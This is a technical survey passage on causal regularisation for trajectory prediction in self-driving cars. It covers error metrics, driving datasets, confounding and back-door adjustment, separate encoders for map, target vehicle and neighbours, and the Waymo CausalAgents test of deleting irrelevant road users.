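# Causal regularisation and the robustness of motion prediction in autonomous driving

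## Motion prediction, unfamiliar scenes and causal terms

Motion prediction, or trajectory prediction, is forecasting where a road user will be over the next few seconds. A self-driving car needs these forecasts for nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians because it must choose its path before they act. Most current predictors are neural networks trained on recorded traffic. They do well on scenes that resemble the recordings, but often much worse in cities, road layouts or styles of traffic that the recordings do not include. Causal regularisation, one proposed remedy, adds a term to the training objective that discourages the network from relying on correlations that hold in the training data but are unrelated to why drivers move as they do.

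### From sensors to a forecast

*Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (Yao, 2026) describes the usual self-driving software as a chain of modules. Perception turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser range-finder) into a list of nearby road users and a description of the road. Prediction forecasts how those road users will move. Planning uses the forecasts as constraints to find a safe path for the car. Some recent systems train a single network to go from sensor input to planned path, although the competitive ones typically keep motion prediction as an explicit intermediate task. The chain is also a simplification because a car that edges into a gap changes what the driver behind will do. Software that ignores this effect tends to drive too cautiously.

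The target vehicle is the vehicle whose future the model forecasts. The other road users in the scene are its surrounding agents, or neighbours. The word "ego" is ambiguous in this literature. Yao uses it for the self-driving car, whereas Zong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*, use it for the target vehicle.

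A predictor's inputs follow from what influences a driver. In their survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025) sort these influences into those internal to the target, those from surrounding agents and those from the environment. In a typical driving dataset, the target and each surrounding agent have a past track, a sequence of positions, headings and speeds, often sampled ten times per second. The environment is represented by a map, which most recent models take in as polylines, chains of points that trace lane centres, lane boundaries, road edges and crosswalks.

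All three kinds of input help, at least when the test data resembles the training data. In *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, which introduced Waymo's motion dataset, Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) trained versions of one recurrent network with different inputs. Given only one second of motion history, the network predicted vehicles' positions over eight seconds with an average error of 2.63 metres, counting only the best of its six guesses. Adding the map cut the error to 1.54 metres, and adding interactions between agents instead cut it to 1.67. With both, it was 1.36 metres, and adding traffic-signal states reduced it only slightly more, to 1.34. But the training and test data came from the same dataset, so these figures measure how informative each input is under the conditions of training, not whether the network would use the map or the neighbours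 sensibly elsewhere.

The output is usually several possible paths, each with a probability, because a car's past track may not show whether it will turn at a junction or go straight on. *MotionLM* (2023) describes Waymo's prediction challenge as requiring six paths for each target vehicle, with a likelihood for each. Most benchmarks score each target separately, which is called marginal prediction. Joint prediction forecasts several road users together so that they do not collide in the prediction.

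### How far off is a forecast?

The standard measures of error are distances in metres between the predicted path and the one the vehicle took. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance over all predicted time steps, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last one. When a model outputs several paths, minADE and minFDE count only the best one. The miss rate is the share of cases in which no predicted path comes close enough to the true one.

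Suppose a model predicts two possible paths for a car over the next three seconds. On path A, the car starts correctly but then takes the wrong lane. On path B, it brakes too early but finishes near the right spot.

| | Error after 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 0.4 m | 0.8 m | 3.0 m | 1.4 m | 3.0 m |
| Path B | 2.4 m | 2.1 m | 1.8 m | 2.1 m | 1.8 m |

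Here path A gives the minADE, 1.4 metres, and path B gives the minFDE, 1.8 metres. Path B ends within the two-metre endpoint threshold, so the forecast is not a miss.

Benchmarks can define metrics with the same name differently. *LANet* (2025) explains that in Argoverse 2, a driving benchmark, the "best" path is always the one with the lowest endpoint error. In the example above, minADE would then be 2.1 metres instead of 1.4. Miss thresholds also differ. Argoverse 2 uses a fixed two metres, Waymo's threshold grows with the vehicle's speed and the time elapsed, and *Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training* (2026) sets it at 0.5. Values of minADE and miss rate are therefore rarely comparable between papers, and the useful comparisons are between models that the same researchers tested in the same way.

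The "min" measures are also lenient. Ettinger and colleagues found that minADE keeps improving as a model outputs more paths, whether or not it assigns sensible probabilities to them. But a planner does not know in advance which of six forecasts will be accurate.

### The recordings

Six datasets recur in the experiments on robustness. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset holds more than 100,000 twenty-second segments from six American cities, selected for interactions such as merges and unprotected turns. Its standard task is to predict the next eight seconds from one second of history. nuScenes is far smaller, with 1,000 twenty-second scenes from Boston and Singapore, sampled twice per second. nuPlan, built for testing planners, contains about 1,500 hours of driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. INTERACTION consists of drone footage of roundabouts, intersections and merges in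 several countries. NGSIM covers 45 minutes of traffic filmed by fixed cameras on two American highways, I-80 and US-101. ETH-UCY combines two small collections of pedestrian tracks, one from Zurich and one from Nicosia in Cyprus.

Some of the causal methods were first tried on ETH-UCY, which contains no lane-bound traffic. Pedestrians can turn much more freely than cars, so a gain on ETH-UCY is only indirect evidence about driving. ETH-UCY, INTERACTION and NGSIM also have no official split into training and test data. Researchers make their own, which makes it easier to construct an unfamiliar test set but harder to compare results.

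### What counts as unfamiliar

Test data are out-of-distribution (OOD) when their distribution differs from that of the training data. Wang and colleagues distinguish changes in the inputs (covariate shift), the outputs (label shift) and the relation between the two (concept shift), and note that several can occur at once. The experiments on causal regularisation are easier to follow when grouped more concretely, by what the researchers changed.

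The most obvious change is a new city or road geometry. Zong and colleagues trained on nuPlan and tested on nuScenes, and in a separate experiment trained on Waymo's data and tested on nuPlan. Because nuPlan and nuScenes share some city maps, the first experiment used only the Pittsburgh part of nuPlan for training, so that the test streets would be unfamiliar. Yao points out that datasets also differ in sensors, processing software, sampling rates and map formats. Zong and colleagues converted their datasets to a common format, which removes some of these differences but not sensor noise or labelling errors. A drop in accuracy across datasets is therefore partly due to differences in how the data were recorded, not only to the change of roads.

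Driving style can change while the road stays the same. Liu, Cadei and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robust and Adaptive Motion Forecasting*, give as examples the distance people keep from one another and the side of the road they drive on. The same past track and map may then lead to a different future, so the model needs to learn from the change and not just ignore it. Liu and colleagues expect limited damage, because a model with the wrong style should still output physically plausible paths, even if they are inaccurate.

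They worry more about changes in spurious features, which are inputs that correlate with the future path in training but do not cause it. In one of their illustrations, noise in the recorded positions correlates with how sharply the path curves, so a network can learn to use the noise to forecast turns. With a different sensor, the correlation may vanish or reverse, causing serious errors even on easy scenes. In their other illustration, busy surroundings and curved paths may occur together because both depend on the place, though neither causes the other.

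Finally, researchers can edit a recorded scene. They delete or alter something that should make no difference, such as a parked car far from the target's route, and run the model again. The streets, sensors and driving style stay the same, so researchers can attribute a large change in the forecast to the edit. However, the edited scene never happened and may look unlike any real one.

A common summary for all but the last of these changes is the generalisation gap, the error on unseen environments minus the error on seen ones. An environment, or domain, is a subset of the data collected under one set of conditions, such as one city or junction. A small gap alone does not show that a model is good, because a model that is equally poor in every environment has no gap.

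### Causes, confounders and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. For example, two cars might approach a junction side by side in adjacent lanes and both brake for a red light. Wang and colleagues use a similar case, in which a red light makes the target vehicle stop and nearby vehicles slow down at the same moment. If Z is the colour of the light, X the neighbour's braking and Y the target's braking, the graph has arrows from Z to X and from Z to Y, but none between X and Y.

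The light is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate although neither influences the other. The correlation arises through the route X ← Z → Y, a back-door path, meaning a path that starts with an arrow pointing into X.

An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the light is red in 40 per cent of scenes, each driver brakes 90 per cent of the time on red and 10 per cent on green, and neither reacts to the other. The target then brakes in 79 per cent of the scenes where the neighbour brakes, and in 16 per cent of those where the neighbour does not. A network trained on these scenes without the colour of the light would learn to treat the neighbour's braking as a strong predictor of the target's.

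An intervention instead concerns what the target would do if something *made* the neighbour brake, regardless of the light. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(X) for this. *Causality, mediation and time* explains that the operation removes the arrow that points to X and leaves the rest of the system unchanged. If the neighbour brakes because a bag has blown across its lane, for example, its braking gives no information about the light. The chance that the target brakes is then 42 per cent, the same as if the neighbour had been made to drive on.

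When the confounder is known, one can compute the effect of an intervention from ordinary observations:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) · P(z)

The formula takes the probability of Y for each colour of the light and averages these probabilities, weighting each by how often that colour occurs overall. In the example that is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. Plain conditioning gives 79 per cent because seeing the neighbour brake raises the probability of a red light, and so its weight in the average, from 40 to 86 per cent. Statisticians call the formula back-door adjustment because it closes the back-door path by holding Z fixed.

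A predictor should not always use the interventional figure. If the data omit the colour of the light, the neighbour's braking is real evidence about it, and a model that ignores this evidence will do worse at this junction. Three of the five driving datasets that Ettinger and colleagues compare omit signal states; the exceptions are their own and one from the ride-hailing company Lyft. However, the braking cue may be misleading at other junctions. Where the neighbour's lane has a separate signal, unrelated to the target's, a model that relies on the cue will still output 79 per cent when the right answer is 42. Causal methods are intended to avoid this larger error, although they lose some accuracy at the first junction.

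In real scenes, whether a neighbour is a cause depends on where it is. A car braking directly ahead in the same lane does force the target to slow down, so no single rule applies to all neighbours. The confounder is also often missing from the data. Wang and colleagues describe methods that estimate it with a neural network and then average over the estimate, but the formula depends on the quality of that estimate, and nothing guarantees that the network has estimated the actual common cause. Researchers also disagree about which arrows the graph should contain.

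### Ordinary training and a penalty

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the model with the lowest average error on the pooled training data. For N recorded examples, each with inputs x and a true future path y, it minimises

R(f) = (1/N) Σ_i ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)

where f is the model and ℓ, the loss, scores a single forecast, for example by squared distance. The formula makes no distinction between a cause and a coincidence. Any cue that lowers the average is worth using, and pooling the data discards the record of where each example came from, which might have shown that a cue works in one place and not in another.

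A regularised version adds a second term:

J(f) = R(f) + λ · Ω(f)

Here Ω is a penalty, a number that grows when the model has some unwanted property, and λ is a weight that the researchers choose. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training. A causal regulariser is a penalty meant to make forecasts depend on causes and not on spurious features. One family of these penalties compares the model's performance across training environments. Another, which includes the method of Zong and colleagues, compares the model's forecasts before and after part of the input is changed.

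For example, two models might be trained on equal amounts of data from two cities. The first relies on a local cue and has an error of 0.6 in one city and 1.4 in the other, an average of 1.0. The second does not use the cue and has an error of 1.1 in both. ERM selects the first. If the penalty is the difference in error between the cities, it is 0.8 for the first model and zero for the second. With λ at 0.5, the totals are 1.4 and 1.1, so training selects the second. The same is true for any λ above 0.125.

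Choosing λ requires judging how different the next city will be, which cannot be determined from the training data. If λ is too low, the model keeps relying on the cue, and if it is too high, the model may discard information that would have been useful in every city. The penalty also depends on the cue having behaved differently in the two cities. If the cue had worked equally well in both, the first model would have had a low error and no penalty, and the problem would not have become apparent until the cue failed in a third city.

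## Why separate the map, the target vehicle and nearby agents

A penalty can discourage a misleading cue only if the training method distinguishes that cue from the rest of the input. One proposal distinguishes cues by source, feeding the map, the target vehicle's past motion and the surrounding agents into separate parts of the network, each with its own safeguard against unstable correlations. The argument for this design is that the inputs influence a driver in different ways, that they change independently of one another from place to place, and that a network that mixes them early can use one as a substitute for another.

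### Mechanisms, shifts and substitution

The road constrains where the target vehicle can go. The map shows which lanes continue and where a turn is possible, but reveals little about when the driver will brake. The target's past motion helps predict its future motion because a car has inertia, and because slowing down or drifting to one side often reveals what the driver intends. Nearby agents also affect the target's motion, since drivers keep their distance, give way and move into gaps.

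Because these mechanisms differ, one can change while the others stay the same. A new city has new junctions, but cars there accelerate and steer as they do elsewhere. Traffic on a single road can be dense at eight in the morning and sparse by ten. Wang and colleagues' survey describes some evidence for independent change from MoSA, a method for adapting a trained predictor to a new place from a few examples. MoSA has separate encoders for the map and the agents. An encoder is the part of a network that turns an input into a compact numerical summary. In the MoSA experiments, the difference between two places could lie in either input. Adapting only the encoder where most of the difference lay worked better than adapting both, presumably because changing more of the network on so few examples leads to overfitting. This supports separating the map from the traffic, but it does not show that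 separating the target from its neighbours helps, because MoSA separates only the map from the agents.

Substitution is possible because the inputs overlap in what they reveal. In an invented example, the lane bends, so that the target will end up 10 metres to the left of its present line. A car ahead in the same lane has already moved 10 metres to the left. Let m be the sideways shift that the map implies and n the shift of the car ahead, and let the model forecast

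a · m + (1 − a) · n

for some weight a between 0 and 1. As long as both cars follow the lane, m equals n and every value of a gives the same correct forecast. Ordinary training has no reason to prefer one value, so the weight depends on accidents such as which input is less noisy or easier to learn from. At a junction where the car ahead goes straight on and the target follows the bend, n is zero and the error is 10 · (1 − a) metres. A model that had settled on a = 0.3 would be wrong by 7 metres.

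Different causes can produce the same trajectory, as Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CausalDrive*, a paper on planning the self-driving car's own path. A driver who intends to turn left and an aggressive driver who intends to go straight on may change lanes in the same way. A network that learns only from the recorded lane change gets no explicit signal about which cause produced it.

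Liu and colleagues also complain that most recent predictors use densely connected networks, which mix knowledge of physics with knowledge of local driving style. When only the driving style changes, engineers may have to retrain the whole network, which takes more data from the new place than retraining one part would.

Separate encoders give the training method a specific input to change, but they do not prevent substitution by themselves. The formula above already keeps the two inputs apart, and the weight is still arbitrary. If training also replaces n with the shift of a randomly chosen car and penalises any resulting change in the forecast, the weight a moves towards 1. But the same penalty does harm wherever the car ahead influences the target, for example by braking.

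### A shortcut for each input

A network can memorise local map geometry instead of learning how roads constrain cars. If the training data cover only a few places, it can identify each place by the exact shape of its lanes and recall what cars usually did there. *OOD Generalization of Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Based on Causal Model* (He, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that learns on straight highway sections and then fails at a roundabout. It also notes that learned predictors can do worse than simple physics-based models in unfamiliar scenes. Zong and colleagues illustrate a less extreme case, in which a model forecasts right turns correctly in one city but wrongly in another where the lanes have a different width and alignment. A network can also learn to associate a map feature with a manoeuvre. In an illustration from *Beyond Patterns* (Wang, Liao and colleagues,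 2025), cars in the training data often accelerate over crosswalks, so a conventional model forecasts acceleration even at a crosswalk where the target stops.

A car that has driven straight for a second will usually drive straight for another, so a network can achieve a low average error by extrapolating past motion and making little use of the road layout. *Beyond Patterns* warns that a model trained mostly on straight paths may neglect features of the scene and miss turns. Unlike the other shortcuts, this one gives too much weight to a real cause of future motion, inertia, which works the same way everywhere. A penalty on cues whose usefulness changes between cities may therefore miss it.

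Researchers disagree on whether models should rely less or more on past motion. *Human Trajectory Prediction via Counterfactual Analysis* (2021), which studies pedestrians, treats the surroundings as the biased input and aims to make the model focus more on the pedestrian's track. Its method makes one forecast from the real track and another from an imagined one, such as steady motion in a straight line, then subtracts the second from the first. The difference is meant to be the effect of the person's own motion.

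A model can use neighbours as a proxy for the road, as in the example of the bend. *Curb Your Attention* (Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues, 2024) describes two cars whose tracks match closely until they reach a junction, where one turns left. A model that relies on the match may forecast that the turning car will keep following the other, and a self-driving car acting on that forecast could hit the turning car. These examples are illustrations, but the problem also occurs in recorded traffic, where deleting neighbours that human labellers considered irrelevant changes the forecasts of leading models.

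### What counts as stable

To build a safeguard, researchers must decide which influences on motion will still hold in a new city. They usually express this decision as a causal diagram, and the published diagrams differ. *Generative Causal Representation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Motion Forecasting* (2023) divides the influences on pedestrians into stable and changing ones, much as Liu and colleagues had done earlier. In *CaDeT*, Pourkeshavarz, Zhang and Rasouli (2024) instead look for causal and spurious patterns within each driving scene.

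| Work | Inputs | Stable or causal | Changing or spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Tracks, no map | Physical laws | Motion style; sensor noise and crowding |
| *Generative Causal Representation Learning* | Tracks | Physical laws, traffic laws, social norms | Motion style |
| He and colleagues | Tracks | Driving style, social interaction | Map and road layout |
| Zong and colleagues | Map and tracks | Road topology, traffic rules | Lane width, road alignment, traffic conditions |
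| Ahmadi and colleagues | Map and tracks | Neighbours that influence the target | Other neighbours |
| Pourkeshavarz and colleagues | Map and tracks | Causal patterns among lanes and agents | Spurious patterns among lanes and agents |

The clearest conflict is over driving style. Liu and colleagues expect it to vary from site to site, whereas He and colleagues treat it, along with social interaction, as stable across environments. Both positions are plausible for some part of driving behaviour. Drivers everywhere avoid hitting the car in front, but the gap they leave differs between countries.

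The position of He and colleagues is also unclear. Their diagram has one node for stable factors and another, D, for changing factors such as the map. They justify the arrows from D to the past and future tracks by saying that driving style influences speed, but they have classed driving style as stable. *Generative Causal Representation Learning* gives nearly the same justification, which fits there because its changing factor is motion style. He and colleagues also list the past tracks of surrounding vehicles as environment-specific information, while treating interaction with those vehicles as stable. Their network receives vehicle tracks and motion states, not a map, and has to infer D from them, so in practice D can be anything in the tracks that varies with the place.

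Part of the disagreement arises because "stable" can describe either the values of an input or the rule that connects them to a driver's behaviour. The lanes of a new city have unfamiliar shapes, but drivers still follow lanes. A penalty that reduces the influence of the map because its values change would discard a rule that holds almost everywhere. Driving on the other side of the road, by contrast, changes the rule itself. The same distinction helps explain how He and colleagues treat nearby agents, whose tracks differ from place to place even if drivers react to them in similar ways.

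Zong and colleagues divide the map to avoid discarding all of it. They assume that the way roads connect is stable, while widths and alignments vary. Their network receives both kinds of information together and reserves a fixed share of the encoded map features for the stable kind, so training has to ensure that the right content ends up there. They also list traffic conditions among the things that change between cities, but their intervention does not change the encoded tracks.

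Ahmadi and colleagues do not address the stability of the map. Their model, CRiTIC, summarises the map, attaches the summary to each agent's track and then estimates which agents influence which. They removed map elements from a later stage of the network to isolate the links between agents, and left links between agents and the map to future work. They define influence as Granger causality, under which one agent causes another's motion if adding the first agent's past improves a prediction made from the second agent's own past. A neighbour that brakes for a red light slightly before the target does would count as a cause even if it had no influence on the target. Ahmadi and colleagues also leave such confounders to future work.

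Pourkeshavarz and colleagues challenge the idea of sorting by source more directly. In their example, one car overtakes the target vehicle while a third car approaches in the opposite lane. They regard the road constraints and the overtaking car as causal for the target and the oncoming car as spurious, so the causal group includes both the map and one of the two nearby agents. This division depends on the details. On a narrow road, the oncoming car may force the overtaking car to cut in early, which makes the target brake.

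Knowing whether a feature came from the map, the target or a neighbour therefore does not settle whether the model should rely on it. The three-way proposal also needs a division within each input, which Zong and colleagues attempt for the map and Ahmadi and colleagues attempt for the neighbours.

### Neighbours matter only given the map

A deeper objection to separating the inputs is that they interact. A car in the next lane may be irrelevant if the lanes stay apart but decisive if they merge, and a pedestrian on the pavement matters far more beside a crosswalk than beside a fence. A model that computes separate contributions from the map and the neighbours and then adds them cannot represent these interactions.

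Suppose the presence of a neighbour at a merge leaves the target 4 metres further back after three seconds, and that neither a merge nor a neighbour has any effect alone. If the four possible situations are equally common, the additive model with the lowest average squared error gives these forecasts:

| Situation | True setback | Additive forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No merge, no neighbour | 0 m | −1 m |
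| No merge, neighbour | 0 m | 1 m |
| Merge, no neighbour | 0 m | 1 m |
| Merge, neighbour | 4 m | 3 m |

The model's forecast is off by a metre every time. It predicts that a neighbour will delay the target even when their lanes never meet, and it underestimates the delay when their lanes merge.

The inputs are also linked by shared causes, including traffic lights and the shape of the road, which affects every vehicle's track. The target influences its neighbours as well. If it slows down, the car behind slows down, so deleting the target's past from the input does not delete all the information about it. Requiring the encoded inputs to be statistically independent would therefore discard true information about the scene.

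Changing one input while keeping the others can also produce impossible scenes. If a straight road replaces a roundabout but the cars' tracks stay the same, the cars leave the road for no reason. A network trained on such scenes may learn to ignore the map, because the map no longer matches how the cars move. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues avoid changing the links in a scene directly because they fear this would make it unrealistic. Instead, they alter the network's internal features by amounts estimated from the variation in the training data. This limits the size of the change but does not guarantee that the result corresponds to a real scene.

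The usual reply is to separate the encoders but let their outputs interact later. The causal argument requires only that one mechanism can change without the others; the inputs may be correlated, and their effects need not be additive. Several existing designs use separate encoders in this way. Zong and colleagues encode tracks and map separately before joining them. Liu and colleagues use one encoder for stable features and another for style, and a small network uses both outputs to compute a correction to the stable features. A change of style can then alter the forecast without the model having to relearn the physics.

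Wei and colleagues control the interaction most explicitly. They first construct the path that the self-driving car would take on an empty road, using the navigation command, the map and the car's current state. A fixed procedure finds the nearest suitable lane, follows its centreline through the junctions that the command allows and sets a speed from the current speed, the traffic rules and the curvature. The result covers four seconds in steps of half a second. One part of the network learns to reproduce this path and receives no features that describe other agents. Another part receives the path, the map and the agents, and learns how the human driver departed from it:

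final path = empty-road path + correction

The formula contains a sum, but the correction depends on the map and the empty-road path as well as on the neighbours. In the merging example, the correction can be 4 metres when the lanes meet and zero when they do not. Neighbours can alter the final path, but the model cannot rely on them to infer where the road goes, because the empty-road path has to be right without them.

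This separation is harder in prediction because the self-driving car has a navigation command, whereas another driver's destination is unknown. A predictor would therefore need several empty-road paths and a probability for each. The separation is also incomplete, because both parts of the network share features extracted from camera and lidar data, and these features could carry information about neighbours. Traffic lights are also still a problem. The empty-road speed depends on static constraints, so the correction would presumably have to account for a stop at a red light, and the network might attribute that stop to neighbours that stopped at the same time.

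*CausalDrive* scores 91.2 out of 100 on the first version of NAVSIM, a planning benchmark derived from nuPlan, and 89.5 on the second, matching or exceeding the best earlier systems. These results show that the division need not make a planner worse, but not that it keeps a predictor accurate in an unfamiliar city.

Designers therefore have to choose how freely the later stage can combine the encoded inputs. With no limits, it can learn the same substitutions as a network that mixes the inputs from the start. If the limits are too strict, it makes the same errors as the additive model. Rearranging the encoders can't supply a missing common cause, such as the state of a traffic light, which has to be recorded or estimated.

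### Tests of the parts

No known method penalises or intervenes on each of the three inputs separately, so researchers have tested the proposal only in parts. Zong and colleagues intervene on the map features, Ahmadi and colleagues restrict the influence of neighbours, and *Human Trajectory Prediction via Counterfactual Analysis* replaces the target's past trajectory. The three methods use different networks and training data, and the last was developed for pedestrians.

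*Beyond Patterns* is the closest match. Its causal diagram has separate nodes for the target's past motion X, the surrounding agents T and the map S. All three influence the future path Y. The map also influences the target's past motion and its neighbours' motion, so the diagram includes it as a common cause. The model encodes each input separately and then makes two interventions.

One is a back-door adjustment for the map. A generative network adds noise to the encoded map and removes it again, which produces n variants, and the model averages its forecasts over them:

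Ỹ = (1/n) · Σ_i g(X, s_i, T)

where g is the predictor and s_i is one variant of the map. The equal weights are an assumption, since nobody knows how often each variant would occur. It is also questionable whether a predictor should average over roads when it knows which road the target is on. The adjustment estimates the effect of past motion across typical roads, whereas the planner needs a forecast for this one.

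The other intervention replaces the target's past with zeros, runs the model again to get a second forecast Ỹ_c, and subtracts it from Ỹ. This is meant to remove the neighbours' misleading influence. But if g were a sum of one term for each input, the subtraction would completely cancel the map and neighbour terms, including any real effect of a car braking ahead. Neighbours can affect the difference only through their interaction with the target's past. In the actual network, a learned component combines the two sets of features, so the cancellation may not be complete.

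The results are encouraging but do not isolate the effect of either intervention. On ordinary nuScenes data, the model's minADE over five paths is 1.17 metres, against 1.18 for NEST, an earlier model by an overlapping group of researchers. When the researchers blanked out 40 per cent of the input frames, the causal model's error rose to 1.26 metres and NEST's to 1.37. With strong noise that grew with the curvature of the path, the errors rose to 1.40 and 1.59 respectively. But the comparison with missing frames may favour the causal model, because its second forecast already trains it on tracks made of zeros.

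Wang, Liao and colleagues also trained the model in one of four nuScenes districts and tested it in the others, and report that it remained robust there. Three of the districts are in Singapore and one is in Boston, so in many of these tests the training and test districts are in the same city and have the same traffic rules.

Removing the causal components raised the error on nuScenes from 1.17 to 1.59 metres, more than removing any other part of the model. But this version lacked both interventions and had a simpler final stage, so the increase cannot be attributed to the map, the target's past or the neighbours. The model also has no penalty for any of the three inputs, only losses for path and manoeuvre accuracy. To measure how much each of three separate safeguards contributes, researchers would have to train eight versions of one network, one for each combination, and test them all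 in the same unseen city.

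## Deleting irrelevant road users from Waymo scenes

If a predictor relies only on road users that influence the target vehicle, deleting the others should leave its forecast unchanged. Roelofs, Sun and colleagues tested this on Waymo's motion data in *Causal Agents* (2022). People labelled the influential road users in each scene, and the researchers then deleted the rest and reran three leading predictors of the time. In most scenes the error barely changed, but in some it changed by more than a metre, and occasionally by as much as eight metres. The labels and altered scenes form the CausalAgents benchmark, which Ahmadi and colleagues, among others, have since used to evaluate their own methods.

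### Who matters to the driver

The target in every scene is Waymo's own recording car, because its cameras and lidar show the road only from its position. Labellers watched the 20-second segments of the validation set and marked every car, cyclist or pedestrian that would influence a human driver in that position, including through something it was likely to do. They were to mark an agent when in doubt, because deleting a real influence would spoil the test, while leaving in an irrelevant agent only makes the test milder.

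Five people labelled each scene, and an agent counts as causal if any of them marked it. Even under this generous rule, only 13 per cent of the agents in a scene are causal on average. Causal agents are on average 28.4 metres from the car, compared with 49.4 metres for all agents. Cyclists are the most likely to be causal, followed by vehicles and then pedestrians. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that this is because cyclists share the road with the car, while many vehicles are parked and many pedestrians are on the pavement.

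All five labellers agreed on most of the causal agents, but 24 per cent of them had a mark from only one labeller. On average, each labeller was the only one to mark about 5 per cent of the causal agents, and a sixth labeller would probably have added nearly as many more. Some of those would be over-cautious guesses, but the non-causal group probably still contains a few agents that matter. The public release, Google's *causal agents* (2022), lists each labeller's marks separately, so other researchers can apply a stricter or looser rule for what counts as causal.

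### Four deletions and one measure

Roelofs and colleagues made four altered copies of the validation set. In the first, they deleted every non-causal agent. In the second, a milder version, they deleted a random sample of the non-causal agents, equal in number to the scene's causal agents. In the third, they deleted static agents (those that move less than 0.1 metres), and in the fourth, the causal agents. They deleted an agent by marking its track as invalid at every time step, after checking that each model ignores invalid tracks.

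They scored every new forecast against the path the car took in the original recording. This is fair when deleting non-causal agents, if the labels are right, because the driver would have done the same without them. Without the causal agents, the driver might have gone faster or chosen another path, so a larger error is not necessarily a fault in the model. The copy of the data without causal agents serves mainly to check that the models respond to relevant neighbours at all.

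The measure of error is minADE over six predicted paths, averaged over horizons of three, five and eight seconds. But a comparison of average minADE before and after deletion hides changes in opposite directions. Roelofs and colleagues therefore take the size of the change in each scene first, and average afterwards:

S = (1/n) · Σ_i |e′_i − e_i|

where e_i is the minADE in scene i with all agents present, e′_i is the minADE after deletion and n is the number of scenes. Suppose the error rises from 0.3 to 0.5 metres in one scene and falls from 0.5 to 0.3 in another. The average error is 0.4 metres both times, but S is 0.2, half the original error.

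### How much the forecasts changed

Of the three predictors, MultiPath++ is built on recurrent networks and has 125 million parameters. Scene Transformer and Wayformer have 15 and 42 million parameters respectively and use attention, which computes how much weight to give each agent or map element. Roelofs and colleagues trained each predictor to predict only the recording car's motion. They also trained versions of MultiPath++ and Scene Transformer to predict the motion of all the agents that Waymo's challenge requires. The table gives the results of deleting every non-causal agent.

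| Model | minADE, full scene | minADE after deletion | Per-scene change (S) | S as share of original error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 m | 0.395 m | 0.141 m | 37.5% |
| Scene Transformer | 0.250 m | 0.265 m | 0.067 m | 26.8% |
| Wayformer | 0.393 m | 0.406 m | 0.101 m | 25.7% |
| MultiPath++, all agents | 0.900 m | 0.945 m | 0.226 m | 25.1% |
| Scene Transformer, all agents, joint | 0.493 m | 0.504 m | 0.170 m | 34.5% |
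| Scene Transformer, all agents, marginal | 0.305 m | 0.328 m | 0.081 m | 26.6% |

Average error rises by only 2 to 8 per cent, whereas the per-scene change is 25 to 38 per cent of the original error, because improvements in some scenes offset much of the worsening in others. For MultiPath++, average error rises by 0.019 metres, which is the total worsening minus the total improvement, divided by the number of scenes. The per-scene change of 0.141 metres is the two totals added together, divided by the number of scenes. Worsening therefore contributes 0.080 metres and improvement 0.061. Deletion improved the forecast in 43 per cent of scenes.

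The choice between absolute and relative change affects which model looks most robust. The version of MultiPath++ trained on all agents has the largest absolute change in the table but the smallest relative change, because its original error was so high. Later predictors may be more robust. In *Super Agents and Confounders*, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) measured relative changes of 12.7 and 17.0 per cent in two of them.

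Because minADE ignores the probabilities that models assign to their predicted paths, Roelofs and colleagues also report mean average precision, which accounts for them. This score fell for all six models, by between 1 and 9 per cent. Deleting irrelevant agents therefore makes predictions somewhat worse on balance, though by much less than one might expect from the per-scene figures.

The next table shows results for the other deletions, which help to interpret these numbers. The averages cover all six models, and the shares of improved scenes are for MultiPath++.

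| Agents deleted | Per-scene change (S) | Scenes where the forecast improved |
|---|---|---|
| All non-causal | 0.131 m | 43.0% |
| Non-causal, as many as there are causal | 0.051 m | 49.6% |
| Static | 0.089 m | 51.0% |
| All causal | 0.145 m | 42.7% |

The models give more weight to causal agents than to non-causal ones. When equal numbers are deleted, deleting causal agents changes the error by 0.145 metres, nearly three times the 0.051 metres for non-causal agents. Deleting all the non-causal agents changes the error almost as much as deleting all the causal ones, but non-causal agents outnumber causal ones by almost seven to one.

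Models may be more sensitive to the deletion of causal agents only because those agents are closer. Roelofs and colleagues picked the non-causal agents for the milder test at random, without matching their distances to those of the causal ones. They also found that a model's sensitivity usually falls as the deleted agents get farther away. A model that gave more weight to anything nearby, relevant or not, could produce much the same pattern.

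A small change in the forecasts is not always good either. Roelofs and colleagues also measured the distance between the most similar pair of predicted paths before and after deletion, without reference to the true path. Wayformer's forecasts changed least when non-causal agents were deleted, but also when causal ones were, so it seems to respond less to neighbours in general. Ahmadi and colleagues point out that a model that ignored every neighbour would get a perfect score for robustness to deletion.

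### Four possible explanations

Roelofs and colleagues suggest four reasons for the sensitivity, with some evidence for each. One is overfitting. A network might learn that a certain number of parked cars in a distant car park goes with a certain path, a pattern that holds only in the training data. MultiPath++ began to overfit after about 210,000 training steps, and when they continued training it to a million, it became more sensitive to deletion. In one scene, its most probable path included an unnecessary slowdown after the irrelevant agents were deleted.

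Another possibility is that scenes with few agents are rare in the training data, so the models have not learned to handle them well. All the models became less stable as the share of deleted agents grew, which fits this explanation. But the same trend would appear if each irrelevant agent had a small influence on the prediction and these influences added up.

The models may also use neighbours instead of the map to infer where the road goes, as in the earlier example of a car following a bend. In one scene, after the non-causal agents were deleted, MultiPath++ predicted some paths that turned right in the middle of a straight road. The model still had the map, which contained enough information to rule those paths out. This explanation most directly supports treating the map and the neighbours separately. However, the researchers chose to inspect these scenes because the forecasts had changed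 so much, so the evidence suggests that the substitution probably occurs but not how often.

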